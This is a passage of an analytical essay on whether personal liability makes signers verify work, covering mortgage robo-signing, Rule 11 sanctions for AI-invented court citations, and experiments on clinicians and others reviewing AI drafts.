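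Investigators found the same practice, which became known as robo-signing, at the other large companies. For *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012), the inspector general of the federal housing department (HUD) interviewed 22 people who signed affidavits for the bank. Some admitted signing up to 600 documents a day, and most checked only that their own name was typed correctly. In March 2008 a manager had told them to sign each morning's delivery by noon and suggested setting aside 30 minutes. They often signed more than 100 affidavits in a morning, so half an hour would have allowed about 18 seconds each.

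One middle manager at Wells Fargo had her staff read and verify the affidavits before signing them. She planned to do this for two weeks to show how many more people the department needed. Within days the backlog was so large that her superiors noticed and told her to go back to signing without reading. If her account is right, the company could keep to its schedule only if staff didn't check the affidavits they signed.

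Several signers admitted in depositions that they knew what they swore was untrue, and others could not define the word "affidavit", according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *‘Robo-signers’ were no experts*. A Florida lawyer released the depositions. The affidavits described the signers' own conduct, but thousands of false ones still went to court because for years hardly anyone asked the signers what they had done. This is a problem for the idea that a certificate works better if it describes what the signer did.

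Requiring a notary's signature as well did not help much either. The HUD Office of Inspector General's *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012) found that notaries at three of the five largest companies routinely did not watch the person sign, as they are supposed to. One Bank of America notary said the bank expected him to notarise 75 to 80 documents an hour and judged him on whether he did. A Chase employee gave another kind of second-hand assurance, testifying that she had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge".

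It is harder to say how many of the affidavits were wrong. The inspector general's staff looked at 36 from Chase, and the bank could produce records supporting the debt for only four. Three of those four had errors in the interest or late charges. The sample is tiny, and missing records don't prove that a borrower owed nothing or was up to date on payments.

The companies had internal checks, but the Federal Reserve testified to the House Financial Services Committee in July 2011 that internal audits and self-assessments had failed to identify specific weaknesses. According to the HUD Office of Inspector General (2012), Bank of America halted court foreclosures in early October 2010 to review its procedures, then announced on 18 October that it had found no problems but would resubmit 102,000 affidavits.

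In 2012, the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. The settlement required signers to review the evidence themselves and barred the companies from paying staff by volume in ways that encouraged haste.

### When lenders' lawyers had to sign

New York's courts responded by requiring another signature, from the lender's lawyer, who had more to lose than the earlier signers. From 20 October 2010, the lawyer had to confirm with the lender that someone had properly reviewed the documents, and then certify that the documents were accurate to the best of his knowledge. The certification in *Citimortgage, Inc. v. McGee* includes the words "my own inspection of the papers filed with the Court".

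New foreclosure cases dropped from an average of 3,500 a month to 775, according to the New York State Unified Court System's *2011 Report of the Chief Administrator of the Courts* (2011). Filings in New York would probably have fallen even without the new rule, because mortgage companies had halted foreclosures across the country in September (GAO's *Mortgage Foreclosures* (2011)). Other counts show a smaller drop. The courts later put the 2011 total at 16,655, or nearly 1,400 a month (Brooklyn Eagle's *Courts see foreclosure filings rise even with new stringent requirements* (2014)), and a property-data company reported a 41% fall that year (Newsday's *Foreclosures drop in NYS because of delays, report says*).

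The cases that lenders started and then abandoned are more persuasive evidence. A lender could start a case without the lawyer's certificate but needed it to bring the case before a judge. By 2012 thousands of cases had stopped between these two steps, including about 6,000 in Brooklyn and Queens, according to the New York State Unified Court System's *2012 Report of the Chief Administrator of the Courts* (2012). Court officials concluded that the lenders couldn't meet the certificate requirement. A national halt would not explain why lenders kept starting cases and then stopped just before the lawyer had to sign.

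So a signature can make people hesitate even if nobody plans to re-inspect the work. These lawyers, though, were signing during a national scandal, with their own licences at risk. Filings then recovered to a projected 44,035 in 2013, and the New York State Unified Court System's *2013 Report of the Chief Administrator of the Courts* (2013) took this as a sign that banks had become better able to comply. The banks may have put their records in order, or their lawyers may have got used to signing. The courts counted cases but did not re-examine a sample of the certified papers, so we can't tell from the figures which explanation is right.

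### Pay, volume and consequences

| Signer | Who pays the signer? | How much does each sign? | Who looks afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York landlord | Nobody, and he saves money by skipping the repair | About 200 certificates a year for each watchlist building | City inspectors, who see about half of the most serious repairs |
| Gujarat auditor, old system | The plant he audits | Up to 15 plants a year per audit team | Hardly anyone |
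| Gujarat auditor, new system | A central fund | Up to 15 plants a year per audit team | Engineers, who re-measure 20% of readings |
| Mortgage employee | The lender | Up to 10,000 documents a month | Hardly anyone, until homeowners' lawyers did |

Gujarat's auditors had a light workload under both systems, so that alone was not enough to produce honest certificates. But a workload like Stephan's makes it impossible to check every document. If verifying an affidavit took ten minutes, verifying 10,000 a month would take ten people working full time, and no bonus or fine could make one person do that.

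New York re-inspects a larger share of its certificates than the engineers did in Gujarat, but with much less effect. One likely reason is that the city rarely punishes a false certificate. Another is that a New York landlord has to pay for a repair before he can truthfully certify it, whereas a Gujarat auditor, once a central fund was paying him, could report heavy pollution without losing anything. If independent inspectors certified the repairs instead, they would be in a position more like the auditor's, but the city would have to pay for far more inspections.

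The department has suggested charging fees to buildings on the watchlist and hiring more lawyers to pursue false certificates. It could test these measures on a random half of the list. Inspectors already try to visit nearly every repair in those buildings, so comparing the rates of false certificates in the two halves would show whether landlords sign more truthfully when a false certificate costs them money.

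## Have sanctions made lawyers check AI-written court filings?

The certification that New York's courts required of foreclosure lawyers resembled one that lawyers already make in federal court. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs or files a paper certifies that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. This must be true to the best of her knowledge, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The requirement of a reasonable inquiry makes Rule 11 a negligence standard.

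Courts provide a large test of whether personal liability makes people check AI-produced work. Lawyers now often draft with AI, and when a judge finds an invented case in a filing, the judge usually explains publicly who wrote the filing, who signed it and what the signer did before signing.

### Three versions of Rule 11

The original 1938 rule required lawyers to sign their pleadings but punished only wilful violations, and courts rarely enforced it, according to Varsity Tutors, a bar exam study guide. In 1983 the rule's drafters added the duty of reasonable inquiry, which judges were to assess objectively, and made sanctions mandatory whenever a judge found a violation.

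Lawyers responded by filing a great many motions accusing one another of breaking the rule. A sanction usually meant paying the other side's legal fees, so an accusation could be profitable. Mandatory sanctions also gave a lawyer who discovered her own mistake a reason to defend it, since withdrawing a claim looked like admitting a violation. Critics thought the rule also discouraged legitimate claims, especially in civil rights cases.

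The 1993 version of Rule 11 lets judges decide whether to punish a violation. It also requires an opponent to send the lawyer a sanctions motion 21 days before filing it, and the lawyer can avoid the motion by withdrawing or correcting her paper in that time. According to Florida Justice, a legal website, most Rule 11 motions fail because of this procedure. Judges can still raise a violation themselves, but the 21-day period makes a careless lawyer less likely to be punished if she is willing to back down once an opponent objects.

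It is hard to tell whether the 1983 rule made lawyers investigate more. In November 1990, researchers sent federal trial judges a questionnaire about it, and 583 of 751 replied. The researchers also examined case files in five districts and found that sanction rates varied a good deal. But judges see only the finished filing, so they can't observe how long the lawyer spent researching it. Lawyers know how long they spent, but they have an obvious reason to say the rule made them more careful. Even a truthful answer wouldn't show that the extra work caught any errors.

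### Who signed in *Mata v. Avianca*?

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a serving cart had hurt his knee. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, did all the legal work but was not admitted to practise in the federal court in Manhattan, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the papers. In March 2023 LoDuca filed a document Schwartz had written, which relied on court decisions that ChatGPT had invented.

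In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the lawyer Peter LoDuca signed a court filing that his colleague Steven Schwartz had written after using ChatGPT for the research. Just above LoDuca's signature, the filing declared under penalty of perjury that its contents were true and correct. Judge P. Kevin Castel found that LoDuca had checked the filing for style and grammar but had read none of the cases it cited. LoDuca trusted Schwartz, his colleague of more than 25 years, although he knew that Schwartz didn't practise in federal court.

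Avianca's lawyers soon replied that they could not find seven of the cases. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it. When Castel ordered LoDuca to produce the decisions, Schwartz wrote an affidavit for him, attached what ChatGPT had supplied and took it to him. LoDuca looked it over and signed. Schwartz had already searched for one of the cases without finding it, but he told the court that he "just never thought it could be made up".

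Castel fined the two men and their firm $5,000 between them. He found that both men had acted in bad faith, citing "acts of conscious avoidance" and false statements to the court, including LoDuca's claim that he needed more time because he was on vacation. He wrote that the record would look quite different if they had told the truth about the cases when Avianca first questioned them. The fine is therefore weak evidence of what happens to a signer who is merely careless and admits it at once.

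The court required an admitted lawyer's signature, but LoDuca's did nothing except allow Schwartz's work to be filed. Other judges have punished signers in the same position. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), eight of the nine cases cited in a filing did not exist, and the judge fined the drafter $3,000 and two other lawyers who had signed it $1,000 each. One of those two later asked to appear in *Glenn Wilder and others v. President and Fellows of Harvard College*. The judge there treated his failure to review the Walmart motions as ample grounds for refusing, which may well have hurt him more than the fine.

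### The Oregon local counsel

The largest American penalty in this area came in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over a winery. Joanne Couvrette's lead lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, practised in California, so he needed a local lawyer to join him before he could appear in Oregon's federal court. Timothy Murphy agreed to do so.

According to *Oregon AI Sanction*, an analysis by Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, the plaintiffs filed three briefs between January and May 2025 that cited 15 nonexistent cases and contained fabricated quotations from eight real sources. The defendants pointed out the first two fake cases in April, but the brief filed in May had six more. Brigandi then submitted amended briefs that left out the fake cases but kept the statements of law they had supposedly supported. Judge Mark Clarke called this an attempted cover-up and dismissed the plaintiffs' claims.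 He also thought Couvrette had probably used AI to draft the briefs, since nobody rebutted the evidence that she had.

Clarke fined Brigandi $15,500, using rates from Oregon's Court of Appeals of $500 for each fake case and $1,000 for each fabricated quotation. He worried that lawyers would treat fixed fines as a cost of doing business, so he also made the lawyers in the case pay $94,704 of the defendants' legal fees, bringing the total to about $110,000.

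Murphy had to pay 15% of the fees, or $14,206. The ABA Journal reported that he told a newspaper he had no part in researching, writing or checking the briefs with the fake cases, and had neither signed nor filed them. He did tell the court that he had glanced at the first brief three days after Brigandi filed it. Murphy had signed Brigandi's application to appear, attesting that he understood the local rules, one of which requires local counsel to "meaningfully participate" in the case.

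The judge punished Murphy for inadequate supervision, not for failing to look up the citations. He wrote that local counsel doesn't ordinarily have to verify a colleague's citations but must contribute more than a bar number and a signature (order excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *$14K Sanction for Local Counsel's Not Meaningfully Supervising Out-of-Jurisdiction Counsel*, 2026). After an earlier mistake by Brigandi, the court had also told Murphy to help ensure that the team followed the rules, and Murphy had developed "serious concerns" of his own. A local lawyer who had received no warning might not have been sanctioned.

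A penalty also deters less if the court can't collect it. In June 2026 Brigandi had still not paid the $15,500, and in July he told the court that he had never used AI. The plaintiffs have appealed later rulings in the case.

### Counting the fake citations

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about false citations and other material invented by AI systems. He generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, so the database omits fakes that nobody noticed. An entry may record only a warning.

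Robert (2026) reported in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the database had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Vaquill counted the American entries on 12 October and found 885 involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. The cases involving lawyers numbered 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

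These figures seem to show that sanctions have failed, since the number of lawyers caught multiplied after *Mata* made headlines around the world. Individual cases also suggest this. According to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, an Alabama lawyer who had been told about one invented precedent promised it wouldn't happen again, then cited more nonexistent cases in the next sentence. One New York filing attributed a false quotation to *Mata* itself.

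But the number of failures can rise while the failure rate falls. Suppose, using invented totals, that American lawyers filed one million AI-assisted papers in 2025 and four million in the part of 2026 that Vaquill counted. The number of papers with a recorded fake rose from 207 to 361, but the rate would have fallen from about 2.1 to 0.9 per 10,000. The database also leaves out lawyers who read about *Mata* and started checking every citation, so it includes only those whom the threat of sanctions didn't stop.

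Nobody knows how many court papers are written with AI. The best estimate comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, which examined complaints, the documents that begin lawsuits, in four state courts. In Santa Clara County, California, the share of examined complaints with signs of AI drafting rose from almost none in 2022 to more than a third in 2026.

That estimate is shaky. When the researchers changed one detector's settings, the share of the same Santa Clara complaints it flagged ranged from 10% to 98%. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* had criticised an earlier paper on court filings for relying on a commercial detector whose accuracy test included no legal text. The Stanford team addressed this by calibrating detectors on filings in which someone had almost certainly used AI, taken from Charlotin's database. But those filings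 come from careless lawyers, and a good lawyer who rewrites an AI draft may leave few traces of it. Even a perfect estimate of AI use in complaints wouldn't provide the missing total, because fake citations usually turn up in briefs.

More people are also representing themselves. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) found that the share of federal civil cases brought by plaintiffs without lawyers rose from 11.33% to 16.94% after generative AI became widely available. These plaintiffs have no licence to lose and often can't afford a legal database, but Rule 11 applies to them too. Their growing numbers could raise the overall count even if lawyers had become more careful.

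### Why did the count fall in 2026?

Worldwide, the database recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By 23 November it had recorded 117 for the fourth quarter, and at that rate the full quarter would have about 200.

Some of this fall will disappear, because Charlotin often finds decisions months after they are issued. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reported about 712 cases in the database late in 2025. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the latest total leaves 944 from earlier years, about a third more. Adding a third to the fourth quarter's count would bring it to roughly 265, still far below the first quarter's count.

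Sanctions may explain some of the fall in cases, but Charlotin attributes it mostly to better AI models and tools. If he is right, cases should have fallen about equally among lawyers and people representing themselves, since both can use the better tools. If sanctions caused the fall, it should be larger among lawyers, who have more to lose.

*Handling Hallucinations* (UNC Law Library, 2026) reports that Charlotin's database had 1,058 American cases at the start of June 2026, about 40% of them involving lawyers. By October it had 1,492, with 39% involving lawyers. Lawyers therefore made up roughly 38% of the cases added over the summer, so there is no sign that they improved faster than everyone else. This is weak evidence, because the additions include older decisions and a small error in the 40% would change the result. The database records the date and type of party for nearly every case,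 which would allow a proper comparison of the two groups.

Some evidence also goes against Charlotin's explanation. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checked the more than 8,000 citations the models produced. The early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but the later GPT-5.1 did worse, inventing or garbling 6.57% of its citations. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.1, and lawyers may have moved to paid tools that search real cases, so Charlotin could still be right about 2026.

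### When does looking up a citation pay?

Suppose a brief has 20 citations, each takes three minutes to look up, and the lawyer values her time at $400 an hour. Checking them all costs $400. If each citation independently has a 6.57% chance of being false, the chance that the brief contains at least one false citation is:

1 − (1 − 0.0657)²⁰ ≈ 74%

Among the American lawyers' cases with a monetary award, the median was $3,000. For an award of that size, checking is financially worthwhile if a false citation has more than an 18% chance of leading to one. A chance that high seems plausible when an opponent is reading the brief, but only 158 of the 587 entries recorded an award. Many lawyers received only a warning, though the embarrassment may have hurt them more than losing $3,000 would have.

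Now suppose that better software reduces the error rate to 0.5% per citation. The chance of at least one false citation falls to about 9.5%. Even if the lawyer is certain to be caught and fined, the expected fine is only $286, which is less than the $400 check costs. Better tools can therefore reduce both the number of false citations and the number of lawyers who look for them, so we can't conclude from a falling count that lawyers have started checking.

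Judges also tend to be more lenient with lawyers who quickly admit their errors. In a different Oregon case, *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock*, a firm that had cited two invented cases promptly admitted it and took steps that satisfied the court, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026). Like the 21-day rule, such leniency encourages lawyers to correct errors but makes it less risky to skip the check and wait for the other side to complain.

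### An unusually easy error to catch

A fake citation is about the easiest serious error to find in professional work, because any reader can use the citation to check whether the case exists. The opposing lawyer also has a financial reason to check, since exposing a fake can win the motion. People who read an engineer's drawings or a resident's note rarely hope to find errors.

Opposing lawyers don't always point out fake citations, though. The Ninth Circuit (2026) described an immigration appeal in which a lawyer's opening brief cited two nonexistent cases and attributed invented quotations to two real ones, and the government's answering brief mentioned none of this. The lawyer later called the fake cases "typographical errors". The court suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months and fined each $2,500.

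Free tools now make the basic check even cheaper. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes one from the Free Law Project, a non-profit, that matches citations against more than 18 million in its database but can't tell whether a real case supports the argument. The table combines Hicks's account of what catches each error with a test by Liu and colleagues, who inserted mistakes into excerpts from old appeal briefs and had GPT-5 look for them using legal databases and the web.

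| Error | What a person needs to catch it | Share GPT-5 caught |
|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | A citation lookup | 100% |
| The citation leads to a different case | A citation lookup | 97.1% |
| The case doesn't contain the quotation | The text of the case | 82.6% |
| The case doesn't support the point | A careful reading of the case | 84.0% |
| The page number is wrong | A copy with official page numbers | 18.2% |
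| A later court overturned the case | A service that tracks later rulings | Not tested |
| The argument gives away a point the client needed | A lawyer who knows the client and the case | Not tested |

The result on page numbers was poor mostly because free databases often leave them out. The percentages also don't show how often GPT-5 raised false alarms, which would waste a lawyer's time.

Courts catch the errors at the top of the table most easily, so sanctions mainly encourage lawyers to look for those. Errors further down may be more common than the database suggests. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, reports that the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court in New Orleans, now often sees false quotations or false statements of law. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* describes another kind of failure, which looking up citations would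 not have caught. A lawyer received an AI-generated draft agreement from the other side that lacked details the judge's procedures required, although the two sides had already discussed them.

### Should lawyers also certify how they used AI?

Some courts have responded by asking for another signature, usually on a certificate that discloses any use of AI or promises that a person has checked the result. The main objection is that lawyers already have a duty to check what they file. A federal appeals court in New York has held that Rule 11 requires them at least to read the authorities they rely on, and so confirm that they exist. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring an AI certificate in all its cases but decided against it.

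Repeating a promise changes little in the calculation above, because it doesn't make fake citations easier to find, increase the fine or make checking faster. A filer can also truthfully disclose using AI without having read the cases. In *Deleman v. HighLevel*, a man representing himself filed certificates saying that he had used AI. He said at a hearing that he had read the cases he cited, but the judge doubted it because the man didn't seem to know what "consideration", a basic term in contract law, meant.

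It is also hard to define what an AI certificate covers, because ordinary legal research services now have AI built in. In two of the 2026 appeals that led to sanctions, the lawyers named such services among their sources. A lawyer who thought she was using a search engine might honestly certify that she had not used AI. And a rule that singles out AI implies that an invented case is less serious if a person made it up.

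The argument for certificates is stronger when they are aimed at people who don't know the existing rule. Most of the Americans in the database represented themselves, and Liu and colleagues found that courts' instructions for such people did not mention AI, invented citations or the penalties for them. A line such as "I have opened and read every case cited here" would make clear what they have to do, especially if the form linked to a free lookup tool. It would also name the exact act, as the most successful of the honesty oaths did.

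For lawyers, a specific certificate would mainly make misconduct easier to prove. LoDuca could argue about what counted as a reasonable inquiry, but if he had certified that he had opened the cases, he could not have argued about whether he had. Any proposal to add AI to Rule 11 itself should offer a similar gain over the current wording. Courts can also require certificates only from people who have already given them a reason to ask. The Ninth Circuit required two years of certificates from the firm it sanctioned, and a Maine court told a man who had filed fabricated citations to vouch for the accuracy of his future citations.

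## Do people who answer for AI output catch its errors?

More than 100 health systems already use AI to help clinicians with their messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. When a physician approves an AI-drafted reply to a patient, it goes out in her name, so sending it is much like signing it. Checking the reply is harder than checking whether a cited case exists, which a lawyer can do in a few minutes, because the physician has to decide whether the advice is right for that patient.

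### Twenty physicians and four bad drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well physicians check such drafts. They gave 20 practising primary care physicians around Baltimore and Washington 18 AI-drafted replies each to edit and "send" in a simulation. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. One misspelled a drug's name, another gave outdated advice about Covid vaccination, and a third failed to address signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

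In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 19 of the 20 physicians sent at least one of the faulty AI-generated replies. At least 13 missed each error, and the average physician missed two thirds of the errors. Only five dealt with the mistake about the child. Yet 90% said they trusted the drafts, and 75% called them safe.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least four physicians per draft must have edited something else and left the error in. A record that a physician edited a draft is therefore poor evidence that she checked it.

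A sample of 20 is small, but it can still rule out some possibilities. If 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar physicians who would miss it is about 41% to 85%, so the true share could be half or four fifths. But if nine in ten such physicians would normally catch the error, the chance that only seven of 20 would catch it is less than one in 100 million.

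The study also can't show how much of the problem the AI caused. All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so we don't know how many would have missed the blood clot when writing their own replies. They also knew the patients were fictitious, which may have made them less careful, and that researchers would look at their answers, which may have made them more careful.

Wrong advice can mislead specialists too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build confidence, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures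 were 79.7% and 19.8%.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an older experiment that had the comparison group the physicians' study lacked. In it, 80 students performed simplified flying tasks on a computer. Half had an automated monitor that prompted them to respond to events, but it failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The monitor also gave six false instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the researchers had told them that the monitor could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

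This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for contrary evidence. People can show this bias and still do better work overall with the machine than without it. Across all 100 events, the students with the monitor responded correctly to about 89, and those without it to about 84. Similarly, a hospital could send better replies on average after introducing AI drafts, even if its physicians became worse at noticing dangerous drafts.

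### Does it help to tell people they are responsible?

Psychologists began testing this long before language models existed. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported that students in a flight simulation made fewer automation errors if researchers told them they would answer for their accuracy or their overall performance. These students also checked the system's advice more, according to *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023). *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a smaller experiment in which 52 students identified targets in a combat simulation. Those with a less reliable aid made more mistakes, unless they were accountable for their performance.

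By contrast, when Mosier, Skitka and others put professional pilots in a simulated modern cockpit, making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, reported a similar link in two groups of participants.

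The researchers did not assign the feeling of responsibility at random, so their results don't establish that signers need to feel responsible. Careful pilots may simply be more likely to say that they feel accountable. The difference between students and pilots fits the audit firms' argument that naming partners adds little when they are already accountable. Students in a laboratory normally have nothing at stake, so telling them they must answer for the result changes their situation. It changes much less for pilots, who have spent years in a job where mistakes can kill people.

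The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing instrument readings they had expected but that never appeared. This is a problem for certificates that require signers to state what they did, because a physician could honestly state that she had compared a draft with the patient's record when she had only assumed what the record contained.

Kupfer and colleagues tested reminders of responsibility in hiring. Participants chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard that sometimes gave poor recommendations. One group received general information about the system, another learned that it could make errors, and a third group read about their responsibility for the decision. The warning about errors made people check the applicants' details more thoroughly, but the reminder of responsibility did not.

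People who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, though this was only a correlation. The reminder was weaker than the accountability psychologists usually study, because being told a decision is yours doesn't mean anyone will ask you to explain it.

Skitka had found something similar with 144 students. Ordering them to verify every automated instruction did not significantly reduce the number of false ones they followed, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Adding a second crew member to help monitor the system didn't help either, which suggests that a countersignature may not solve the problem. But students who were taught about common errors with automation and how to avoid them followed an average of 2.59 of the six false instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. The lesson had no effect on how often they missed events that the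 automated monitor failed to announce.

By the formula for when a check pays, a warning about the error rate might work better than a reminder of liability. In the earlier negligence example, the engineer's $800 check is worthwhile only if she thinks the chance of an error is above 1.6%. If she believes it is 1%, she won't check, and since she already knows she is liable, a reminder gives her no new reason to. If she learns that the true figure is 4%, the check becomes worth $2,000 to her.

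*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a trial in which 400 people solved logic and estimation problems with AI advice. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting the words the AI was unsure of, and advice that only hinted at the answer. Each reduced over-reliance in some versions of the experiment, but they generally did not make people better at following good advice and rejecting bad advice. Some participants became more confident after relying on the AI when they shouldn't have.

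### Paying people to find the errors

Experimenters can't threaten to sue participants, but they can pay them for accuracy. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent test. The researchers showed 2,784 people ten tables from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Beside each table was a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and participants had to accept the figure or mark it as wrong. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves to control the errors.

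They varied three things at random:

- whether people who marked a figure as wrong also had to type in the right one;
- whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong;
- whether the most accurate 10% of participants would receive a bonus of £0.75.

The bonus made no meaningful difference to accuracy on the seven remaining tables, and neither did the accuracy of the first three figures. The bonus result is weak evidence about the effect of large penalties, because the average participant could expect to gain only 7.5 pence from the bonus, on top of £1.95 for doing the task.

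People who had to type a correction marked fewer figures as wrong, so they missed more of the AI's errors but also rejected fewer of its correct figures. These effects roughly cancelled out, and overall accuracy did not fall. But the two mistakes are rarely equally serious in professional work. A physician who needlessly rewrites a good reply wastes a few minutes, while a patient may die if the physician misses a blood clot.

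The formula was based on the assumption that a signer could correct any error without further work. But an engineer who finds a wrong load may have to redraw much of the bridge design, and the experiment suggests that even having to type one number deters some people from correcting an error.

The version of *Bias in the Loop* published in 2026 reports that people's existing attitudes to AI were the best predictor of their accuracy. Sceptical participants caught more errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct figures. Only 1,230 of the participants had answered the survey about their attitudes. Because those attitudes weren't randomly assigned, the result doesn't show that making people more sceptical would make them more accurate, though it might help an employer choose reviewers.

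Detection rates varied widely by type of error. Participants caught 82% of the figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. A signer who checks the work because she is liable for it still needs to know those rules to catch such errors.

The total time participants spent was almost uncorrelated with their accuracy. After Beck and colleagues controlled for other differences between people, those who took longer caught more errors but also raised more false alarms. Even a log showing that a physician spent a full minute on a file would therefore be weak evidence that she had caught its errors.

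For *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind offered a much larger bonus. They asked people to judge whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were accurate. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI fact-checker. Participants earned a bonus equal to an hour's pay if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% of them right.

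The table gives their accuracy on the sentences about which the AI fact-checker was least confident.

| Help from the AI fact-checker | Accuracy without a bonus | Accuracy with a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 72.4% |
| Evidence, reasoning and a verdict | 69.8% | Slightly lower |

None of the differences between the two columns was statistically significant. The bonus may have helped people who worked alone on harder sentences. Their accuracy on sentences that the fact-checker had got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, which was only just significant. But people who saw the fact-checker's verdict still followed it too often when it was wrong, even with an hour's pay at stake.

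The reward may not have motivated many participants, because they averaged about 70% and may have thought the 80% target was out of reach. Jain and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and others in which larger payments for accuracy did reduce over-reliance, so the evidence on financial rewards is mixed.

The information the AI fact-checker displayed had a clearer effect than the bonus. Showing people only search results and quotations raised their accuracy overall and did not lower it when the AI was wrong, whereas showing them the AI's reasoning and verdict together misled them. The second nurse in a medication check has the same problem when her colleague tells her the dose before she has worked it out. The benefit of showing only the evidence disappeared as people became better at the task.

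### How long does a real check take?

People use AI drafts to save time, but checking them thoroughly may use up the time saved. Researchers at Dartmouth College analysed 146,000 conversations involving patients at a large rural health system. The university's announcement, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, reported that physicians may spend longer editing AI drafts than they would spend writing the replies themselves.

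*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) didn't measure this directly, because no physician edited a draft. The study used about 144,000 of the conversations to train models and tested drafts replying to 700 other messages, 100 of them partly synthetic. An AI judge compared each draft with a clinician's reply to the same message and estimated how much the clinician would have had to add and delete to turn the draft into that reply.

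By this measure, the best models would reduce editing by only 25–26%. Drafts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the large commercial models, covered 43% of what clinicians had written, but only 20% of the content in its drafts matched anything in the clinicians' replies. Tim Burdick, a family physician on the team, said a physician who has to edit 75% of a message may spend more time and energy than she would writing it from scratch. He guessed the share needing edits would have to fall below 30% before drafts brought a substantial benefit.

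These estimates probably overstate how much physicians would edit, because a draft can differ from what a physician would have written and still be good enough to send. Using one clinician's reply as a draft for another reduced the estimated editing by only 24%, about the same as the best AI drafts. Newer models may also do better than the ones in the study.

The comparison also showed that the models often failed to ask about symptoms. Clinicians did so in 36% of their replies, while models without special instructions or training did so in only 2%. In one example, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux was worried about constant nausea. The AI drafted a reply suggesting that she might need to adjust her diet, but a physician asked whether she could be pregnant. Nothing in the draft was obviously wrong, so a physician who read only the draft could easily have approved it.

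Measurements from practice suggest that drafts save a little time. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the records of 75 health professionals at a large system in New York City, who used only 19.4% of the drafts. The software also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that never received a reply, which gave staff more to read. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, which appears to describe the same study, reports that using a draft shortened the response time by about 20 seconds, or 7%, which implies that a reply normally took a little under five minutes.

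Suppose a physician spends three minutes reading a patient's message and record and deciding what to advise, then two minutes writing the reply. If she still makes the decision herself, an AI draft can save her at most two minutes. If her clinic expects her to answer five times as many messages in the same time, she has one minute for each and has to let the draft decide. She has no time to check it, much as Cigna's physicians had no time to read the files when they refused claims in batches.

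### Bonuses, licences and blame

Participants in all these experiments had much less at stake than a professional signer. They risked losing a 75-pence bonus or having to explain themselves to a researcher, while a professional can lose a licence, so the results can't show that serious personal liability would fail to make signers check. Laboratory sessions are also short and contain many errors. Four of the 18 drafts in the physicians' study were faulty, but if only one draft in 500 is dangerous, a physician may see nothing but good ones for weeks. Biro and colleagues point out that people become more complacent as automation becomes more reliable. A professional signer may therefore have less reason than a participant to expect an error in the next document, despite having more reason to be careful.

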